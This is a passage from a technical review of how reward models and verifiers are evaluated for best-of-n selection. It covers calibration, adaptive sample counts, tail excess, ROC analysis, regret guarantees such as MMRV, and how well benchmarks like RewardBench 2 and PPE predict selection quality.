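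These decisions don't always require calibrated probabilities. If the budget allows the system to send exactly 20% of prompts to the stronger model, it can send the 20% with the lowest scores, so only the order of the scores matters. But this means comparing scores from different prompts, and a preference model's scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. These constants can make the order wrong even when best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt, works perfectly.

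A developer with labelled answers can also try different cutoffs and keep the one that earns the most. If answers are reliable enough only at verifier scores of 0.97 or higher, the developer can set the cutoff there without treating 0.97 as a probability. This amounts to calibrating the verifier at a single point. Calibrating the whole range is more useful when costs differ between users or change over time, because each user can calculate a threshold without new labels.

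### Deciding how many answers to sample

Best-of-n normally uses the same n for every prompt, which wastes computation on easy prompts and may be too little for hard ones. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, vary n according to the predicted chance of success. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Reaching a target C requires

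n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

For a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, the system needs 2 answers when p, the chance that a single answer is correct, is 0.9, 7 when p is 0.5, and 44 when p is 0.1. If the predicted p is 0.9 but the true value is 0.5, the system stops after two answers and has a 75% chance of a correct one. The system must also be able to identify the correct answer.

Average calibration isn't enough here. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for every question, but the true success rate is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.1 for the other half. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the formula gives 7 answers for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. On the hard half, that chance is only 52%, so the average over all questions is 76%. The chance of at least one correct answer isn't a linear function of p, so errors on easy and hard questions don't cancel.

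Park and colleagues therefore predict a cautious lower estimate of p. They start with a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. Its score can be read as the chance that the policy will reach a correct final answer. They had language models begin solutions to 500 training questions and finish each partial solution many times to measure its success rate. They then fine-tuned the reward model's output layer to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of this rate. The true rate should exceed the 10% quantile about 90% of the time.

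In the main experiment, they used this lower estimate to choose between 1 and 64 answers for each question, with a target of 99%. The original, uncalibrated reward model then picked the best of the answers, since ranking didn't require calibration. The results on MATH500 were:

| Policy | One answer | 64 answers | n set by original scores | n set by calibrated scores | Share of the 64 answers used with calibrated scores |
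|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 34% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

With the original scores, the system sampled about one answer per question, so best-of-n brought almost no gain. The formula gives n = 1 only when p is at least 0.99, so the original model must have predicted near-certain success on almost every question. It made the same prediction for a policy that succeeds 23% of the time as for one that succeeds 80%, because it has no information about which policy will answer. Using the same scores only to rank 64 answers raised the weaker policy's accuracy to 47.6%.

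With calibrated scores, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the accuracy with all 64 answers, using 23% to 64% of the compute. The system used about four times as many answers on the hardest questions as on the easiest. These figures don't show how much of the reduction in compute a smaller fixed n would have achieved.

ECE explains only part of the improvement. For Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning lowered the ECE on MATH500 only from 0.098 to 0.086, yet accuracy with a variable n rose from 79.9% to 83.7%. Park and colleagues computed this ECE over partial solutions, using the middle estimate, but their method chose n from the lower estimate, before the policy had written anything. Using the more cautious estimate and predicting better at that point probably mattered more than reducing the average error.

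The method saved little on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems, which are harder, and used at least 91% of the 64 answers there. Accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0% for R1-Qwen-7B and rose from 11.7% to 18.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These differences are weak evidence either way, because there are only 60 problems and each is worth 1.7 points.

Park and colleagues also tested beam search, which keeps several partial solutions, extends each by one step and drops the lowest-scoring ones. They raised R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 82.8% to 87.4% by using the calibrated scores to set the number of extensions, with 37% of the usual number of generations.

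### Combining several rewards

Adding two rewards makes score sizes matter even when the system only selects an answer. Suppose one reward model measures helpfulness and another measures safety:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum with helpfulness halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Halving the helpfulness scores changes the winner from A to B, even though it doesn't change which answer is more helpful. The proof that increasing transformations don't change the best-of-n choice applies to transformations of the final score, not of one component. Adding a constant to one component for all answers to a prompt still doesn't change the winner, because it changes every sum by the same amount.

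Calibration gives the components a common scale, but it doesn't determine how they should be weighted. The developer has to decide separately how much helpfulness is worth giving up for a safer answer, which is a judgement about values.

Combining calibrated probabilities of two properties also requires knowing how the properties are related. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct and a 70% chance of being safe, multiplying gives a 49% chance that it is both, which is right only if the two are independent. Otherwise, the true chance can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Two well-calibrated probabilities can therefore produce a badly calibrated combined probability, so a system that accepts answers only if they are both correct and safe should check the calibration of the combined probability too.

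## Which measurements predict the quality of selection better?

Best-of-n with a single reward model and a fixed n depends only on the order of the scores, so a metric that predicts its quality better than ECE should measure that order. The top of the order matters most, because best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring answer. ECE and ranking accuracy instead average over all pairs.

### What best-of-n depends on

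Gui and colleagues write the expected quality of best-of-n as a single integral. Take one prompt and sort the policy's answers by score. An answer at quantile u scores higher than a share u of the others. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at that quantile. Then

expected quality = ∫ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

An answer at quantile u is selected if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n answers can be the one selected, so quantile u has weight n·u^(n−1). With n = 1, every quantile has the same weight. With n = 64, 47% of the weight lies above the 99th percentile, since 1 − 0.99^64 = 0.47.

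Suppose a reward model orders a prompt's answers perfectly, except that the top-scoring 1% are worthless. Let Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile and 0 above it. Only about 2% of pairs include one of the worthless answers, so ranking accuracy is 98%. The expected quality is:

| n | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.08 |

At n = 64, choosing with this reward model is hardly better than choosing at random, and at n = 256 it is much worse. A test with four answers per prompt would rarely reveal the problem, because only 4% of sets of four contain an answer from the top 1%.

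The value of one more answer has a similar formula. Going from n to n + 1 changes the outcome only if the new answer scores higher than the current best. The gain is therefore a weighted sum of the rises and falls in Q. A change at quantile u has weight u^n (1 − u), the probability that the current best lies below u and the new answer above it. For n = 64, the weight is largest near the 98th percentile.

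Gui and colleagues used this formula to prove that quality can decline as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, and that the curve of quality against n never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can stop at the first n where adding another answer no longer improves quality, because no larger n will give higher quality.

### How errors behave at extreme scores

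Whether Q falls at the top depends on the shape of the reward model's errors. Consider a score equal to the true quality plus an independent error, where a correct answer has quality 1, a wrong one has quality 0, and half of the answers are correct. A score of 10 could come from a correct answer with an error of 9 or a wrong answer with an error of 10. The chance that the answer is correct depends on how much rarer the larger error is. For errors with a scale of 1, the chances are:

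| Error distribution | Score of 4 | Score of 10 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 71% | 60% | 55% |

Normal errors become rare so quickly that an answer with a very high score is almost certainly correct. Laplace errors have exponential tails, so an error of 10 is e times less likely than an error of 9, and beyond a certain point higher scores add no information. The t distribution has heavy tails, so an error of 20 is nearly as likely as an error of 19, and an extreme score gives almost no information about the answer.

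As n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n therefore approaches 100% with normal errors, levels off at 73% with Laplace errors, and rises before falling back towards 50% with heavy-tailed errors. The best n is 11 in the t example and 5 with one degree of freedom, which makes the tails even heavier.

A higher correlation between score and quality delays the decline without preventing it. In simulations with heavy-tailed errors (2.5 degrees of freedom), Gui and colleagues found that raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32.

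Normally distributed errors can also cause a decline if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. The highest scores then come mostly from bad answers with large positive errors, and with enough samples the selected answer is worse than a random one. In one such simulation, the reward model ordered 83% of pairs correctly, but quality peaked at n = 32 and then fell. Either heavy tails or unequal errors could explain the declines that Gao and colleagues observed.

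No experiment can rule out a decline in quality beyond the largest n tested. For any quality curve measured up to some n, one can construct a reward model whose curve matches it almost exactly up to that n and later falls back to the average quality of the policy's answers.

### Tail excess on public data

Gui and colleagues propose measuring the quality of the top-ranked answers directly, with a metric called tail excess. It is the average true quality of the answers the reward model scores highest minus the average true quality of all answers to the same prompt. With 32 answers per prompt, they compare the top four with all 32. A negative value means that the top four are worse, on average, than a randomly chosen answer.

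The share of answers that counts as "top" determines which problems the statistic can detect. The top eighth corresponds to an n of about 8. For the invented reward model whose top 1% of answers are worthless, the tail excess of the top eighth is still +0.37, so a developer planning to use n = 64 would get no warning.

They tested the statistic on data from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark built to find out which quick measurements of a reward model predict the results of RLHF. The data contain 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models, on five tasks where programs can check the answers. Testing 13 reward models gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. Six had a negative tail excess, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. For four of these, a single random answer was better than any best-of-n choice. The worst case was InternLM2-7B, where going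 from n = 1 to n = 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

The wrong programs with top scores looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more often included a description of what the function does. The problem also depended on which model wrote the code. For the reward model Eurus-7B, the tail excess was +0.13 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.13 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

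To see whether the statistic is useful in practice, Gui and colleagues split each combination's data in half. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they chose the best n from that half and tested it on the other. For the six combinations with negative values, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using n = 32. A softer rule that usually picks the highest-scoring answers did about equally well.

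Tail excess predicted where a smaller n would help, with an AUC of 0.983. Ranking accuracy reached 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. Ranking accuracy probably did nearly as well because the six reward models were poor at ranking programs in general. They ordered only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly, so anyone checking ranking accuracy would have rejected them. The public data contain no clear case of a reward model that ranks well overall but fails at the top. The simulations show that such cases are possible, and they would be a better test of whether tail excess adds anything to ranking accuracy.

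### Calibration by rank

The curve Q(u) resembles a reliability diagram, but its horizontal axis shows score quantiles instead of predicted probabilities, and it has no diagonal to match. Temperature scaling changes neither the curve nor a best-of-n choice. For best-of-n, only the curve's height near its right end matters.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibration" for a different operation. Its calibrated reward is the probability that an answer scores higher than a random answer from the starting policy, with ties counting as half. If A, B, C and D from the earlier example were the policy's only answers and equally likely, their calibrated rewards would be 0.625, 0.875, 0.375 and 0.125, and tripling the scores wouldn't change these values.

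The mapping from scores to quantiles uses no information about true quality, so even a reward model that ranks every answer backwards is perfectly calibrated in this sense after the conversion. Balashankar and colleagues report that reward models are usually miscalibrated, meaning that raw scores don't rise in proportion to rank, which they checked with 100 answers to each of ten prompts. The same models could have high or low ECE. Plotting the Q(u) curve also requires labelled answers, because the mapping gives only the horizontal axis.

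Converting scores to quantiles can't improve a best-of-n choice, but it can change training. Balashankar and colleagues estimated the quantiles from 100 answers per prompt, so each estimate is within 0.14 of the true quantile with 95% probability. They then trained a policy for use with best-of-4 on the reward e^(10u), where u is the estimated quantile. This reward is about 150 at the median, 8,100 at the 90th percentile and 22,000 at the top, so training concentrates on the kind of answer that best-of-4 would select.

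A larger reward model judged best-of-4 answers from the trained policy against best-of-4 answers from the starting policy. The win rate was up to 3% higher than with the best competing method on a helpfulness task and up to 8% higher on summarisation. Training on plain quantiles, without the exponential, still did better than the competing methods, including PPO on the raw scores, on two of three tasks and about as well on the third. Like the rank-based training results of Choi and colleagues, this suggests that the raw score gaps were of little use to the policy.

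### The ROC curve of a verifier

When answers are either right or wrong, a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve describes how well a verifier separates them. For each cutoff score, it plots the share t of correct answers that score above the cutoff against the share f of wrong answers that do. The area under this curve is the AUC.

The slope of the ROC curve at a given score is how common that score is among correct answers divided by how common it is among wrong ones. Gui and colleagues show that this ratio determines Q. The odds that an answer with that score is correct equal the overall odds for the prompt multiplied by the ratio. Very high scores correspond to the lower left corner of the curve, so the slope there determines how well selection works at large n.

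One can also write the accuracy of best-of-n in terms of the whole curve. If a share s of the answers to a prompt are correct,

accuracy = n s ∫ (1 − s t − (1 − s) f)^(n−1) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

For n = 2 this simplifies to s² + 2s(1 − s) × AUC, so the AUC for that prompt tells us everything about best-of-2. For larger n it doesn't. Take two verifiers on a prompt where half of the answers are correct:

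- Verifier X gives 1 to half of the correct answers and 1/3 to all the others.
- Verifier Y gives 0 to half of the wrong answers and 2/3 to all the others.

Both are perfectly calibrated. Both have an AUC of 0.75 and a Brier score of 0.17. If ties are broken at random, their best-of-n accuracies are:

| n | Verifier X | Verifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 66.4% |
| 16 | 99.3% | 66.7% |

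X can confirm some correct answers, so with enough samples it almost always finds one. Y can only rule out some wrong answers, and a third of the answers it leaves are wrong, however many samples are drawn. The tail excess of the top eighth is +0.50 for X and +0.17 for Y, so this measure separates two verifiers that have the same ECE, AUC and Brier score.

AUC may still predict selection quality well if the verifiers being compared make similar kinds of errors. It tracked selection quality more closely than ECE did among the five SWE-RM verifiers that differed only in their ratio of successes to failures.

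### What a measurement can guarantee

A measurement that usually predicts regret may still allow a large regret in the worst case. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how large that regret can be. The guarantee of a statistic is the largest regret that any scorer with that value of the statistic could cause. It doesn't measure how likely that regret is.

For the Pearson correlation between scores and true quality, the guarantee is very weak. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, there are K answers per prompt, and a scorer picks an answer that is worse than the best by g. The smallest error that could cause this gives both answers the score halfway between them. The squared error is then (g/2)² + (g/2)² = g²/2. A correlation of r leaves a share 1 − r² of the total variation unexplained, and the variation of K answers is at most K/4. So

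g²/2 ≤ (1 − r²) × K/4, which gives g ≤ √(K(1 − r²)/2).

With two answers and a correlation of 0.9, the regret is at most 0.44. With 32 answers and the same correlation, the formula gives 1.74, which is not a limit because regret can't exceed 1. A wrong choice requires errors in only two of the K scores, so it lowers the correlation less when there are more answers. Viola proved that a correlation of r limits regret only if 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K. For 32 answers, r has to be above 0.954, but the highest correlation among the reward models in the PPE data was 0.473.

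The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a statistic from robotics, gives a better guarantee. An answer's violation is the largest gap in true quality between it and any answer that the scorer ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The MMRV is the average violation over all answers and prompts. In the four-answer example, the proxy swaps only A and B, whose golden rewards differ by 0.2, so the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1.

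If the top score is unique, regret is at most K/2 times the MMRV. When the proxy chooses the wrong answer, the best answer and the chosen one each add at least the regret to the sum that MMRV averages. In the example, the limit is 4/2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which equals the actual regret. The other proxy, which swapped only C and D, has the same MMRV and the same limit, but its regret is zero.

The limit that the MMRV places on regret also tightens faster as scores become more accurate. Viola added normally distributed errors to nine published tables of real outcomes. As the errors shrank from 0.08 to 0.01, the limit implied by the correlation rose from 31 to 180 times the average regret, while the MMRV's limit rose only from 4.6 to 6.5 times.

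### Which statistic predicts best-of-32?

Viola also used the PPE data to test prediction. There were 14 scorers, consisting of 13 reward models and a rule based on answer length, and five benchmarks with about 500 questions each. Best-of-32 returned the highest-scoring of the 32 answers to each question. For every benchmark, Viola ranked the scorers by each statistic and by low regret, and compared the two orders with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The medians over the five benchmarks were:

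| Statistic | Rank correlation with low regret |
|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 0.86 |
| Pearson correlation within each question, averaged | 0.82 |
| MMRV | 0.66 |
| Pearson correlation over all questions together | 0.64 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.86 means that the scorer with the higher ranking accuracy had the lower regret in about 93% of pairs of scorers. For a correlation of 0.64, the figure is 82%.

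Most of the weakness of the ordinary Pearson correlation probably comes from pooling answers to different questions. A scorer that gives high scores to all answers to easy questions and low scores to all answers to hard ones gets a good correlation, even if it can't tell good answers from bad ones within any question. Computing the correlation within each question removes this effect.

The statistic with the best guarantee wasn't the best predictor. For best-of-32, only one statistic guaranteed anything, an MMRV that limited regret to 0.992. Ranking accuracy has an even looser guarantee than the MMRV because it counts a mistake between two nearly equal answers the same as a serious one. When answers are only right or wrong, however, all the mistakes it counts are equally serious.

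These correlations are higher than a developer should expect when predicting regret on new prompts, because Viola computed the statistics and the regret from the same answers. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on separate answers and found lower correlations, although they also used more answers per prompt and a different correlation coefficient.

Ranking accuracy may also be a poorer guide when there are many more candidates. In another of Viola's tests, 13 quick scoring methods ranked 15,625 neural network designs, and a researcher would train only the 100 with the highest scores. Spearman's correlation over all designs predicted the regret of this choice weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.79 for the share of truly good designs among the top 100. Most designs were never going to be chosen, so how well a method ranked them hardly affected the regret.

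### Choosing one system for every task

Reward models also help developers decide which of several systems to use for everything. They score each system's answers on many tasks and choose the system with the highest average. For this decision, the order within each task isn't enough. Take two systems:

| | True quality, task 1 | Score, task 1 | True quality, task 2 | Score, task 2 | Average quality | Average score |
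|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| System Y | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.9 |

The scores put the systems in the right order on both tasks, so ranking accuracy is 100% and the MMRV is zero. But X has the higher average score because the scores exaggerate the small difference on task 1, and choosing X loses 0.275 in average quality.

Viola proved that no statistic based only on order within tasks can rule out such losses, even at its perfect value. In a published comparison of three robot controllers on 17 tasks, a perfect MMRV would still have allowed a loss of 52 percentage points. The overall Pearson correlation, 0.785, was enough to rule out any loss because it depends on how scores compare between tasks.

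Calibration helps when choosing between systems. If a verifier is calibrated on each system's answers, its average score for a system equals that system's success rate, so comparing averages gives the right choice. A preference model can add an arbitrary constant to the scores for each prompt, but this doesn't affect the choice because it shifts every system's average equally. Score gaps that are too wide on some prompts and too narrow on others can lead to the wrong choice, as happened on task 1.

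### Benchmarks as predictors

Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on a benchmark. Malik and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 quality. They measured quality by average results on seven other evaluations, covering areas such as mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following, with answers written by an 8-billion-parameter model.

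This is stronger evidence than a correlation computed on the same answers, because most of the benchmark's prompts were new and none overlapped with the evaluations. Viola calculates, though, that a correlation over 113 candidates guarantees nothing about the choice between them unless it exceeds 0.987. That threshold applies to the worst case, and the typical case is much better. If benchmark scores and selection quality were jointly normal, choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score would keep 87% of the possible gain on average.

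The parts of the benchmark differed in how well they predicted the quality of selection. Factuality had the highest correlation with the average result, and the mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and code well. Ties, a category of questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, had a lower correlation. It checks that score gaps between correct answers are smaller than the gap between correct and wrong ones, which makes it the only category that tests the size of score gaps as well as the order of the scores. Malik and colleagues attribute its lower correlation to the choice of evaluations, none of which required the skill that Ties tests.

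The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations, and a comparable model trained directly on the preference pairs averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged close to 60.3, provided they matched the policy's base model and training prompts. Mismatched training prompts gave much worse results, as did the mismatched base models mentioned earlier.

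PPE's reported correlation with results after training is 0.80, but it is based on only nine reward models. I roughly calculate a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.96. Viola's worst-case guarantee also excludes nothing at 0.80, because with nine candidates it requires a correlation of about 0.84.

### The measurements compared

The figures in the last column come from different experiments and use different coefficients, so they are comparable only within one source.

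| Measurement | What it uses | What it ignores | Measured link to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Match between implied probabilities and observed frequencies | Errors that cancel between pairs with the same probability | Spearman 0.17 with best-of-1,280 (Wen and colleagues) |
| Ranking accuracy | Order of pairs within a prompt | Size of quality gaps, and where in the ranking the mistakes are | Kendall 0.86 with best-of-32 (Viola); Spearman 0.64 to 0.66 with best-of-1,280 (Wen and colleagues) |
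| Pearson correlation over all prompts | Scores and quality of all answers | Whether agreement comes from the answers or from the difficulty of the prompts | Kendall 0.64 with best-of-32 (Viola) |
| MMRV | Quality gaps between misordered answers | How scores compare between prompts | Kendall 0.66 with best-of-32 (Viola) |
| AUC | Order of right and wrong answers, usually across prompts | Whether mistakes are at the top or the bottom of the ranking | Spearman 0.8 and 0.97 with best-of-32, from five verifiers (Shum and colleagues) |
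| Tail excess | True quality of the top-scoring answers | The order of all other answers, and problems confined to a smaller share at the top | AUC 0.983 for predicting where a smaller n helps, against 0.972 for ranking accuracy (Gui and colleagues) |
| RewardBench 2 score | Mostly the choice of one correct answer from four | The answers of the policy in use | Pearson 0.87 with best-of-16 (Malik and colleagues) |
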